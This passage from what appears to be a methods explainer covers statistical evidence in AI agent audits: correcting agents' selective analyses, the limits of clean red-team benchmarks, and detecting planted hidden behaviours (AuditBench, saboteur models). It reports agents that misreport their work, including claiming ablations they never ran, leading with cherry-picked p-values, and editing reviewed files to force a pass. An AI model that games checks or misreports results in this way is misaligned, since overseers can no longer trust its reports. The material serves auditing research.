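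They tested this on two tasks with no real effect. In one, language models judged whether AI had written 100 peer reviews from 2020, before such tools were widely available. In the other, the models compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The researchers tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a false effect if a model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI, or chose the second day in at least 53% of diary pairs.

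On the next model, 17 of the 23 false effects in the review task (73.9%) disappeared, as did 32 of the 44 in the diary task (72.7%). In the researchers' own preregistered test, six of seven disappeared.

The diary results suggest that most of these effects were luck. Of the 184 valid combinations of model and configuration, 24% reached the 53% threshold. A configuration that had reached it on one model reached it again on the next model 27% of the time, so past success made almost no difference. The 27% is much higher than 5% because the threshold is so low; with 100 pairs, a test with a 5% false positive rate would require 59%.

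Waiting adds little delay, since the median time to the next eligible release was about ten days. But waiting without committing to a plan isn't enough, because four of the six models released after the preregistration still produced a false effect with at least one configuration. A researcher could also preregister many plans in secret and publish only the successful one, so Thomas and colleagues favour public registries.

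This protocol can't directly test a claim about head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, because the next model won't contain that head, and a head in a different position may perform the same function. A researcher could preregister a broader claim, such as that the next open model of a given type will contain at least one previous-token head, along with the procedure for finding it. Testing this claim also requires access to the model's internals. To confirm the original claim, the researcher needs to test the same head on new passages.

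The protocol is more useful for testing the investigator's own tools. If a language model grades a target's transcripts, the researcher can keep the target fixed and preregister the next eligible model as the grader. That would show whether the finding depended on a convenient choice of grader.

### What agents report when there is nothing to find

Sometimes an agent has already used all the data, and nobody can collect more. Gunsilius and colleagues measured how bad this problem can be, then developed a correction for it.

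They simulated an employment programme with 2,000 participants and no effect on any outcome. The agent could choose among nine outcomes, two follow-up times, different groups of participants and different control variables. The prompt asked for "one compelling, defensible finding", but it also told the agent to discuss the alternatives and how exploratory the finding was. The researchers ran each of four agents on 100 such datasets:

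| Agent | Finding with p ≤ 0.05 | Applied its own correction | Gave the corrected p-value in the opening | Said in the opening that the finding fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 58% | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 100% | 25% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 100% | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 96% | 10% | 54% |

The last three columns are shares of the significant findings. The Claude models look better in these columns than in the first because more than half of their significant reports opened with a statement that the finding failed, for example because it was consistent with chance.

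The analyses were sound. In a related experiment with GPT-6-Luna, the programs the agents wrote produced significant results on only 4.1% to 5.9% of new datasets that contained no real effect. The false findings came from choosing the analysis after seeing the data, and a single test on new data would have caught nearly all of them.

### The selection multiplier

To correct a p-value without new data, one has to know how much more often the agent chooses an analysis when its result looks good. People can't forget what they found and start again, but an agent can. Gunsilius and colleagues' method works as follows:

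1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports an analysis with p-value $u$.
2. The researcher draws many smaller samples from the dataset, without replacement.
3. The agent's original program runs on each sample. The researcher sorts the samples into those with a p-value of at most $u$ (the favourable ones) and the rest.
4. A fresh copy of the agent, with the same prompt and no memory, analyses each sample and chooses its own analysis.
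5. The researcher counts how often these copies choose the original analysis in each group.

Sampling with replacement would create duplicate records, which an agent might notice and react to.

Let $a_1$ be the share of favourable samples in which the agent chooses the original analysis again, and $a_0$ the share in the others. If the null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value falls at or below $u$ with probability $u$. The agent's overall probability of choosing the analysis is therefore $u a_1 + (1-u)a_0$, and the selection multiplier is

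$$\lambda = \frac{a_1}{u a_1 + (1-u)a_0}$$

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a p-value this small, given that the agent chose this analysis, is

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \lambda u$$

If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, $\lambda$ is 1 and the p-value stays the same.

In the minimum wage study, GPT-6-Luna reported that a higher minimum wage had increased employment in fast-food restaurants, with a p-value of 0.0252. The researchers then replayed the agent on 3,000 samples of 150 restaurants from the original 410. It chose the same analysis in 143 of 1,135 favourable samples (12.6%) and 133 of 1,850 others (7.2%). Multiplying the original p-value by the resulting correction of 1.72 gives 0.0433. Allowing for the limited number of replays, the upper bound on the corrected p-value is 0.052, so the result is no longer clearly significant.

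On the simulated data with no effect, GPT-6-Luna's median multiplier was 19. With 640 replays per dataset, the correction reduced the model's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. On data from three real studies, with treatments that had no effect, the correction reduced it from 97.1% to 5.9% using 240 replays.

An agent's description of its own search is a poor guide to the multiplier. In a study of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna described its further regressions as a "breadth check", but it was 2.42 times as likely to choose an analysis when the result was favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of 1.00 in the minimum wage study, where it usually refused to lead with the most significant result. Yet it reported significant findings in 74% of the simulated datasets with no effect. The multiplier therefore has to be measured separately for each investigation.

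### What the correction assumes and costs

The researcher has to finalize the prompt before seeing any results. If a person rewrites it after a disappointing run, replaying the agent won't reproduce that person's choices.

The agent also has to be about as selective on the smaller samples as on the full dataset. This can fail if the agent notices a weak effect elsewhere in the full data. In a sample one tenth the size, that effect is about a third as large relative to the noise ($\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$), so the agent may overlook it and behave differently. If the agent is more selective on the full data, the correction will be too small, and more replays won't fix it.

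When replayed, the agent must choose the original analysis often enough to measure how often it does so. In 19 of 99 simulated datasets, no replay chose it, even with 640 attempts. Very open-ended prompts make this outcome more likely. The agent must also implement its analysis correctly, describe it accurately, and recognise when two descriptions mean the same thing.

Replays take most of the time, because an agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the finished program took to run. The researcher also can't keep adding replays until the corrected p-value drops below 0.05, because that is optional stopping again. Gunsilius and colleagues suggest confidence sequences for researchers who want to check the results as they add replays and decide when to stop.

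The method was tested only on tables of people, restaurants and countries. In an investigation of a target model, the equivalent of such a table would be a stored set of independently drawn prompts with their activations or replies. An agent that writes each prompt in response to the last has no such set to resample.

### Why agents' own corrections failed

The agents often tried to correct for their searches. In the minimum wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and applied a standard correction for multiple tests, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70.

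This kind of correction requires listing every analysis the agent might report before it sees the data. GPT-6.1-Sol instead counted the analyses it happened to run. On smaller samples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194, and across the replays it chose 129 different analyses. The list of 26 was therefore too short to give a guarantee, though correcting for it still eliminated the finding. The replay correction gave 0.053 because it adjusts only for how much the choice of this analysis depended on the result.

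The agents were also inconsistent. They never used the corrected p-value as their main result, and GPT-6-Luna left 42% of its significant findings uncorrected. In 49 simulated datasets with a real effect, GPT-6.1-Sol chose the same analysis each time, but it corrected for 18 tests in each of 40 runs and made no correction in the other nine. In its own verdicts, it kept 30 of the 49 real effects. Gunsilius and colleagues also ranked each p-value among those from runs that reported the same analysis on data with no effect, and with this correction they kept 39 of the real effects.

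### Checking that the report matches the work

Both a confirmation test and a replay can mislead if the agent's report doesn't match its code. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) describes interpretability agents that claimed to have run ablations, which switch off a component to see what changes, when their code contained none. Another agent "validated" a circuit by checking that the circuit's components were on the agent's own list.

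Tan's group built MechEvalAgent to catch such problems. It checks three things:

- **Coherence:** whether the plan, code, results and conclusions agree.
- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs, and whether another agent gets the same results without seeing the original report.
- **Generalisability:** whether the finding holds for a new model, new data or a related task.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tested it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by agents and 10 by humans. More than 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. Some failures were minor, such as missing software packages, but others affected the conclusions. One agent wrote that its results "strongly" supported a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another calculated its main score on only the first 20 examples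 without saying so.

MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers identified, and 51 that they had missed. It agreed with the humans on more than 80% of checks, compared with about 45% for versions that couldn't run the code. The human reviewers were three of the paper's authors, one per project. Early versions of MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files they were reviewing to justify a pass, so a reviewing agent should have read-only access.

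Reproducing a result does not correct for selection. If an agent tried 50 analyses and reported the best, rerunning its code on the same data will give the same misleading p-value. The generalisability check can expose the selection effect when it uses new data.

### Choosing an approach

| Approach | When to choose it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| E-values throughout | The claim is clear early on, and each observation is expensive | Some loss of power, and a restart for each new claim |
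| One confirmation on fresh data | The agent needs to explore freely and can get more data | Extra data that the agent can't use for exploration |
| Replay | The data are fixed and the agent has already used them | Hundreds or thousands of agent runs |

Confirming on fresh prompts is the best default for most investigations of a language model. It requires no assumptions about how the agent searched, and testing the French explanation takes 24 pairs instead of hundreds of replays. It can also have more statistical power. When Gunsilius and colleagues added a modest real effect to their simulation, the agents' chosen analyses detected an effect in 67.9% of new datasets of the same size, while replay detected one in 49.5% of the original datasets. With a larger effect, the rates were 98.0% and 87.9%.

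An agent can also use e-values during confirmation. It explores freely, fixes its claim, and then bets on fresh prompts until its wealth reaches 20 or its budget runs out. This is useful when the strength of the effect is unknown, because the agent can stop early if the effect is obvious. If the agent might return to exploring after a failed confirmation, it should require a wealth of 40 for the first claim, double that requirement with each new claim, and use new prompts each time.

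## When an agent may report that it found nothing

Fresh prompts can confirm a finding, but an agent that has found nothing has no finding to confirm. A negative report needs its own rule, because an empty search is evidence of safety only to the extent that the search would have found a problem if there had been one. Suppose that a search raises the alarm with probability $s$ when the target has a problem and with probability $f$ when it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, a negative report changes the odds of a problem as follows:

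$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-s}{1-f}$$

If the agent never raises the alarm, $s$ and $f$ are both 0, and finding nothing leaves the odds unchanged however long the agent searched. So the agent has to know $s$, which it can calculate for a random sample but has to measure for a targeted search.

### Zero failures in a random sample

Suppose the target fails on a share $p$ of prompts, and the agent draws $n$ prompts independently at random. The probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, the agent can rule out any $p$ that would make this probability less than 5%. The limit is

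$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, an agent that has seen 300 replies, all clean, can report a failure rate below about 1%. To report a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean replies.

Checking after every reply does no harm here, because only an unbroken clean run counts as success, but restarting the count after a failure does. Suppose a target fails once in 1,000 replies, and the agent dismisses each failure as a glitch and starts again. After about 19,000 replies on average, it will get the 2,995 clean replies in a row that it needs to rule out that failure rate, and will wrongly do so.

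*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight public test suites. (Red-teaming means trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour.) AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses them all, its failure rate on such prompts is below about 1 in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would still pass the whole set 59% of the time. The largest suite, with 2,100 prompts, lowers the limit only to 1 in 701.

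Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift someone's beliefs. The comparison is between a model with a given failure rate and a safer model with half that rate:

| Clean prompts needed to | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out the rate at 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Double the odds in favour of the safer model | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
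| Multiply those odds by ten | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

If the safer model never failed, the numbers in the last two rows would be about half as large. Either way, they grow in proportion to the rarity of the failure. A developer that can run 100,000 independent prompts can't even double the odds for failures rarer than about 1 in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is that rare, but argues that if one might be, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building bigger benchmarks.

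Kaur found that if the failure rate in question is 1 in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. Both runs point towards the safer model, because a model with that rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts. The result therefore doesn't show that evidence of safety outweighs evidence of danger. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the evidence of danger from one failure is about 26 times as strong as the evidence of safety from a clean run.

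The rule of three also requires independent trials, and a report has to make clear what counts as one trial. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had led to a harmful reply, which puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%. But users receive individual replies, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful replies among the 1,640 sampled.

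Finally, the limit applies only to the collection from which the agent drew its prompts. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Without some reason to think that results carry over, a clean benchmark puts no limit at all on failures in ordinary use. (The benchmarks may be closer to real attacks, which Kaur could not test for lack of a large public collection.)

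### Why targeted search breaks this arithmetic

An investigating agent mostly looks where it expects trouble and follows up on anything odd, rather than drawing prompts at random. This is usually a better way to find problems. *CART*, which uses each test to help choose the next, found more failures than replaying a fixed set of prompts did on every target where the researchers could compare the two. But *CART* (2026) warns that these results do not estimate failure rates in deployment.

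When a targeted search finds no failures, the agent can't infer the failure rate in ordinary use from the number of prompts alone. Suppose it writes 3,000 prompts and sees no failures. The rate may be far below 1 in 1,000 if the prompts aimed at the target's weak spots, but it could be almost anything if the target fails only in Portuguese and the agent wrote only in English.

The prompts in a targeted search also depend on each other. As Kaur points out, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each in response to the last reply, has run only one trial. A second trial would need a different operator or random seed, and no memory of the first. With $n = 1$, the calculation above rules out only success rates above 95% for such a campaign.

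### Estimating what the search has yet to find

Software testers have a similar problem with fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to other programs to make them fail. Testers have to decide when to stop a fuzzer that is no longer finding anything. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a solution from ecology. A biologist who catches insects in a rainforest can estimate how many species remain undiscovered from the number that turned up only once.

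If $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in $n$ trials, the probability that the next trial will show a new kind is about

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

This is the Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes. The estimate comes from treating each of the $n$ trials as if it had come last. A trial would then have shown something new only if its kind appeared in no other trial. This is true of the $f_1$ trials whose kind was seen exactly once, so the share of trials that would have shown something new is $f_1/n$.

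The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* checks this estimate with a simulation of Turing's problem. After 2,000 coded messages, 802 three-letter keys had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next message would use a new key was 802/2,000, or 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

An investigating agent can estimate its chance of finding a new kind of failure from the number of kinds it has seen only once. Suppose it holds a conversation on each of 2,000 randomly drawn topics and finds 25 cases of flattery, nine of invented citations, and one case each of four other kinds of failure. The chance that the next conversation will reveal a new kind is about 4 in 2,000, or 1 in 500, so the agent should not present its list as complete.

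One conversation can show several new kinds at once, which can badly distort the estimate. For example, three of the four kinds might come from a single conversation in which the target deleted a log, lied about it and blamed the user. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), a single run of a program raises the number of code elements seen once from 4 to 1,021, so the estimated probability after 100 runs is 10.21, which is impossible. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain anything seen only once, which gives 0.03. The agent would then count two conversations out of 2,000, or 0.1%. In tests on real software, stopping by the older formula wasted about seven times as much time as stopping by the new one.

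The method also works when the agent has seen no failures, if the agent sorts all behaviour into kinds. Each kind can be split, hypothetically, into a harmless version and a harmful one. All the behaviour seen so far is harmless, so the split doesn't change the counts or the estimate. But the unseen kinds now include every harmful version, so the chance of seeing a new kind is at least as high as the chance of harm.

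For a clean random sample, though, the discovery estimate usually gives a looser limit than the rule of three. If 60 behaviours each appeared exactly once in 2,000 conversations, the discovery estimate is 3%, while 3/$n$ is 0.15%. Discovery estimates are more useful when an agent has already found some failures and is checking whether there are other kinds. The agent should fix its categories in advance, because merging rare kinds lowers the estimate without making the target safer. If no kind has appeared exactly once, the formula gives zero, which is too low, so Lee and Böhme use a count of 1 instead of 0.

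An estimate can fall below the true chance of an unseen failure, and an agent that checks it repeatedly could stop when it happens to be low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit on this chance that is valid whenever testing stops. In the paper's experiments, this limit was above the true value at least 95% of the time throughout testing. Two limits based on Good–Turing were always above the true value, which suggests that they were higher than necessary. The paper's method also worked when one session contained several failures, and when a program judged whether a failure was new by how similar its description was to earlier ones.

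### When the search learns as it goes

The Good–Turing estimator assumes that the chance of hitting each kind of failure stays about the same throughout. An agent that follows up on clues breaks this assumption. Suppose its first 1,900 prompts reveal no failures. It then notices that long coding tasks make the target behave oddly, and its next 100 prompts reveal four new kinds of failure, once each. Using all 2,000 prompts, the estimated chance that the next prompt reveals another new kind of failure is 0.2%. Using only the last 100, which are like the prompts the agent is now writing, it is 4%.

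Böhme first tested the method on six programs with an adaptive fuzzer, for a total of 8.2 months, and found the bias reasonably low. But three years later, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reported that the ordinary estimators systematically and substantially underestimate the risk when a fuzzer learns from its results. An engineer who relies on them to decide when to stop may need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

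Correcting for this is hard. Lee and Böhme compared estimators designed for adaptive fuzzing on eight programs. One, called Reset, gave estimates that were at least 100 times too low on every program, and typically about 2,600 times too low. Another was typically about 70 times too high, and their improved version was typically about 33 times too high. Overestimates waste time, but an estimate that is too low can lead to a false all-clear.

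An investigating agent can avoid this by splitting its budget. It draws some prompts at random from a fixed collection and uses only those to estimate how common problems are. It uses the rest of its budget for a targeted search for problems.

Even a perfect estimate covers only what the search could have reached. Böhme compares this to a net that can't catch animals smaller than its mesh. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the estimated risk applies to an attacker with similar or fewer resources than the tester and a similar or less efficient fuzzer. An agent that spent an hour on a target therefore can't rule out that a more capable attacker would find something in a month.

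### Measuring sensitivity with planted problems

To find out how often a targeted search detects a problem, researchers can plant problems in copies of a model and see how many the agent finds. AuditBench did this with 14 hidden behaviours. It had no clean models, so the table assumes a false alarm rate of 5% for its agent. Egler and colleagues measured both rates in their study of harmful fine-tuning. In each case, somebody thinks beforehand that there is a 10% chance of a hidden problem, and the agent then reports that it found nothing:

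| Agent | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Suspicion after a negative report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, hardest targets, average over tools | 22.2% | 5% (assumed) | 8.3% |
| AuditBench, ordinary chat tools | 35.5% | 5% (assumed) | 7.0% |
| AuditBench, best tool | 58.0% | 5% (assumed) | 4.7% |
| AuditBench, best tool on the easiest targets | 86.6% | 5% (assumed) | 1.5% |
| Egler and colleagues, all tools | 56.2% | 1% | 4.7% |
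| Egler and colleagues, all tools, stricter threshold | 6.2% | 0% | 9.4% |

With ordinary chat tools, a negative report lowers the suspicion only from 10% to 7%. The last row shows an agent that eliminates false alarms by demanding overwhelming evidence before it accuses a model. It seldom accuses any model, so a negative report from it is almost no evidence that a model is free of problems. To bring a 10% suspicion down to 1% with a false alarm rate of 5%, an agent would have to detect about 91% of problems. How low the suspicion needs to fall depends on what is at stake.

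Even with a high detection rate, finding nothing is weak evidence of safety if the false alarm rate is nearly as high. Kaur gives the invented example of a red-team campaign that provokes harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign provokes no harm, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A benchmark of random prompts would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign also provokes harm from 85% of safe models, one failed attempt lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and five independent failed attempts lower them by a factor of less than nine. Kaur notes that developers routinely build models with known problems but almost never publish how often their tests detect those problems.

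These detection rates may be too optimistic for natural problems. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training like theirs may leave clearer traces than a problem that emerged from training more broadly. A target that recognises an audit might also behave better than the models with planted problems did, so the search would detect less than these rates suggest. The AuditBench rates may also be too high because the agent always had to submit ten guesses. If it had been free to report nothing, it might have withheld some correct guesses.

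### Why running the same agent again adds little

Runs of the same agent tend to miss the same things, so repeated negative reports are weaker evidence than they would be if the runs were independent. If one run detects 35.5% of problems, five independent runs would together miss only 11%. After allowing for the extra false alarms from five runs, five negative reports would lower a 10% estimated chance of a problem to 1.6%.

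Suppose half of all hidden problems are easy, with a 66% chance of detection per run, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. The average is still 35.5%, and one negative report still lowers the suspicion to 7.0%. Five negative reports now lower it to only 5.3%, and further runs make almost no difference, because the agent has already practically ruled out the easy problems and flags models with hard ones no more often than clean models.

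In AuditBench, an agent with ordinary chat tools nearly always found a target's concern for animal welfare but usually missed a target's habit of deferring to users. One group of targets criticised AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws, and the agent found this in only 1 of 16 runs. With a tool that starts the target's reply with varied opening words and lets the target continue, the agent found it in 15 of 16. It would take about 43 independent runs with the chat tools to have the same chance of finding the behaviour as one run with the better tool.

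In another case, the target gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this with chat tools, and no tool that examined the target's internals helped. When a tool made the target write the user's side of the conversation, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another that was trained differently. The target invented users who worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of comparing how the target treated people from different companies.

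Changing the tools, the instructions or the underlying language model therefore makes more sense than running the same agent again. Checking whether the agent used its tools also helps, because in two thirds of the AuditBench runs that offered a plain text-completion tool, the agent never called it. A negative report from one of those runs would be misleading if it listed the tool as part of the search. The detection rate should be reported separately for each kind of problem, because an average of 35.5% hides the difference between a behaviour that the agent nearly always finds and one that it finds in 1 run out of 16.

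### Making a passed audit a claim that needs evidence

Zhou and colleagues' method for finding groups of inputs on which a model performs badly can also end in a pass, which has its own null hypothesis and bets.

At each step $t$, the auditor chooses a group of inputs $S_t$, draws a case from it and scores the model's answer. Let $V(S)$ be the model's average score on a group and $q$ the minimum acceptable score. The two null hypotheses are:

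- **The model's null:** $V(S) \ge q$ for every group that makes up at least, say, 5% of cases. If the data reject this, the model has a failure.
- **The auditor's null:** for some step $\tau \le m$, $V(S_t) < q$ at every step $t \ge \tau$. In other words, by step $m$ the auditor will have settled on failing groups and will stay with them. If the data reject this, the model has passed the audit.

The number $m$ is the auditor's budget for finding a failure. If the data reject neither hypothesis, the audit is inconclusive, so an auditor can't report a pass just because time ran out.

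Suppose the minimum score is 85%. To bet against the null hypothesis that the model meets this minimum, the auditor might guess that the model is right only 60% of the time on a suspicious group. Each wrong answer then multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.40/0.15 ≈ 2.67, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85 ≈ 0.71. If the guess is correct, the auditor needs about 16 answers for the wealth to grow from 1 to 20, the threshold for a 5% error rate under Ville's inequality.

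The bet against the auditor's null starts only at step $m$ and is in the opposite direction. If the auditor bets on a score of 95%, each right answer multiplies the wealth by 0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.12 and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.33. The wealth reaches 20 after 27 right answers in a row, and each wrong answer cancels about ten right ones. With a budget of 40, the earliest possible pass is at step 66.

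As mentioned earlier, Zhou and colleagues split the initial stake among games that start at different steps, so that early losses don't weigh down the evidence against the model. The resulting e-process allows for a changepoint, the moment when the auditor starts to find failures:

$$E_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} w_j\, E_{j:t}$$

Here $E_{j:t}$ is the wealth of a game that starts at step $j$ with one unit, and the weights $w_j$ are fixed in advance and add up to 1. In the most powerful version, the auditor also updates its guess of the failing group's score after each answer.

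### Why an audit can't pass early

Zhou and colleagues prove that before step $m$, no valid test of the auditor's null can have power above its error rate, so a valid test with a 5% error rate does no better than one that passes models at random 5% of the time.

The proof compares two audits with a budget of 40. Up to step 25, both auditors choose the same groups. The first is about to find a failing group and stay with it, and the second never will. The data so far can't distinguish the two audits, so any test must pass both equally often. A valid test can pass the first at most 5% of the time, because that audit's null hypothesis is true, so it can pass the second at most 5% of the time too.

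An agent that has found nothing by step 25 may stop, but it can't report a pass. Even 25 perfect answers would not justify one, because the auditor's null hypothesis is about what the search will find by step 40. Zhou and colleagues recommend a larger budget when the stakes are high or failures are likely to be rare. To protect a typical user, the auditor can set $m$ to the number of cases that user might try.

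Whether the theorem applies also depends on what the agent claims. At any point, a random sample can support a limit on the overall failure rate, because that claim doesn't involve what a particular auditor would have done next.

### Two experiments, and the danger of a weak auditor

For the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions, and simulated whether a model got each one right. The minimum score was 85%. Three versions of the model had a defect in chemistry, where their accuracy was 25–40%, 50–75% or 60–77%, and a fourth had no defect. The adaptive auditor didn't know the subject of each question. It trained small neural networks on the results so far to predict which questions the model would get wrong, and sampled from those. Each audit could use up to 250 questions, and the researchers ran each setting 100 times.

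The adaptive auditor was much better at detecting defects than two auditors with fixed sampling plans. It did best with the e-process that allowed for a changepoint and an updated guess. An auditor who knew where the defect was could detect it in as few as 15 to 25 questions. When the model had no defect, none of the methods reported one. (By the rule of three, zero false alarms in 100 replicates means a rate below about 3%.)

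The fixed auditors often passed defective models. These passes were mathematically correct, because if a failing group exists and the auditor would never find it, both null hypotheses are false and rejecting either is not an error. A pass establishes only that at some point from step $m$ onwards, the auditor was sampling from a group that met the minimum. A weak auditor will do that with almost any model. Better auditors also needed substantially more questions to pass the sound model, since they kept sampling the questions it seemed most likely to fail.

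In the second experiment, the auditor tested the language model that extracted social information from 81 clinical notes. It had 2,268 comparisons with human annotations to draw from, and 11 of the 28 categories fell short of the required 83%. Each audit began with 20 random comparisons, had a budget of 40 and could use up to 400. Over 40 replicates, the same adaptive method again had the highest power and needed the fewest comparisons, except for an auditor that knew in advance which categories were weak.

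A weak auditor could easily have passed this system, although more than a third of the categories were failing. Overall accuracy was 88%, above the minimum. An auditor who always drew at random from all the comparisons, and bet on 88%, would typically reach a pass about 310 comparisons after the budget ran out, within the limit of 400.

Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass can certify a model as sound on every large enough group, but only as the audit budget grows without limit, and only if the auditor is certain to converge on a failing group whenever one exists. Some strategies meet this condition, such as sampling at random and fitting a flexible enough model to the results. An agent that invents its own prompts may not meet it, in which case a pass applies only to the kinds of prompts the agent can think of.

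### What the report should contain

Kaur proposes a template for negative reports that includes the type of harm, the procedure, what counts as one trial, the number of trials and failures, the detection rate on a model with a known problem, and the false alarm rate on an acceptable one. Most of this takes little extra work, but in a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials. None of the documents described how strongly the trials depended on each other.

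An agent that gets 3,000 clean replies to prompts drawn at random from a collection can report, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on that collection is below 0.1%. For its targeted search, it can list the kinds of planted problems that the same set-up detects and how often it detects each. If nobody has measured those detection rates, the agent should describe what it tried and leave open whether the model has a hidden problem.

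## Setting the evidence bar by what is at stake

When an AuditBench agent with its best tool finds nothing, an estimated 10% chance of a hidden problem falls to 4.7%. That may be low enough for a model that suggests recipes, but not for one that will write its developer's security code, where a mistake would do far more harm.

### When to act on a suspicion

A developer can make two mistakes: releasing a model that has a problem (a miss), or holding back a model that has none (a false alarm). If the probability of a problem is $p$, releasing the model has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, and holding it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. Holding is cheaper when

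$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the bar is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the bar is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Under that 1% bar, the developer should hold the model at a suspicion of 4.7%, even though the model is probably fine. None of the audits compared earlier would have lowered a 10% suspicion to below 1%.

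Nobody knows the cost ratio exactly, but a rough figure is often enough. Ratios of 30 and 300 give bars of 3.2% and 0.33%, and 4.7% is above both. The formula assumes that holding the model prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only half, perhaps because the next version will have the same problem, the bar rises from 1% to about 2%.

### One body of evidence, several decisions

Suppose the probability that a model has the problem starts at 1 in 1,000, and an agent finds evidence that is 20 times as likely if the model has the problem as if it doesn't. The odds rise from 1/999 to 20/999, which is a probability of about 2%. This is enough to hold the release, but a team that published the problem as a finding would be wrong 49 times out of 50.

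Each decision therefore needs its own bar, and the costs in this table are only examples:

| Decision | Assumed costs | Required probability of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a person to review the evidence | A miss costs 999 times as much as a wasted review | Above 0.1% |
| Hold the release | A miss costs 99 times as much as a needless hold | Above 1% |
| Publish the finding | A false claim costs 19 times as much as failing to publish a true one | Above 95% |
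| Give an all-clear for release | The same as for holding the release | Below 1% |

Raising the probability of a problem from 1 in 1,000 to 95% would take evidence about 19,000 times as likely if the problem exists as if it doesn't. Evidence only about 10 times as likely is enough to justify holding the release.

The starting suspicion also determines who has to produce evidence. If the initial probability of a problem is 1 in 1,000, the developer can release the model unless the investigation turns something up. If it is 10%, the developer first needs evidence of about 11 to 1 against a problem. If the developer later wants to give the model access to more sensitive systems, a missed problem could do more harm, and the earlier evidence may no longer be enough.

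In the sabotage audit by Treutlein and colleagues, the human auditor not only identified the three saboteurs but also said they "would try hard to block broad deployment" of them. For the benign models, the estimated probability of being a saboteur only had to stay below 50%, which makes sense in a game where the aim is to classify models correctly. If a release decision required that probability to be below 1%, the release of a model at 30% would have to wait.

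### When an e-value can update a probability

These calculations use a likelihood ratio. The betting agent's wealth in the French example is a likelihood ratio because the agent bets against a single null hypothesis. But many valid e-values are not likelihood ratios for the alternative that matters.

Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, gives an extreme case. Any test with a false positive rate of $\alpha$ becomes an e-value if it scores $1/\alpha$ for a pass and 0 for a fail, because the average score under the null hypothesis is then 1. For the test of the French explanation that requires 17 hits in 24 pairs, the score for a pass is 1/0.032, or about 31. The score is the same however clear the result is:

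| Hits in 24 pairs | Pass-or-fail e-value | Likelihood ratio for a 75% hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 31 | 7.7 |
| 24 | 31 | 16,834 |

If the explanation had a 5% chance of being right beforehand, 17 hits raise that chance to 29%. Someone who mistook the e-value for a likelihood ratio would calculate 62%. Averaged e-values and e-values converted from p-values can mislead in the same way, so a report should also include the raw counts.

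Even with a genuine likelihood ratio, readers can still disagree about the prior. A ratio of 20 takes a reader who began at 1 in 100 to 17%, and a reader who began at 1 in 10,000 to 0.2%. Only the first would hold the release. The second would need a ratio of 101 to reach the 1% bar. An agent that doesn't know its readers' priors can aim for a ratio that would convince the most sceptical reader it needs to persuade.

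### What a higher bar costs

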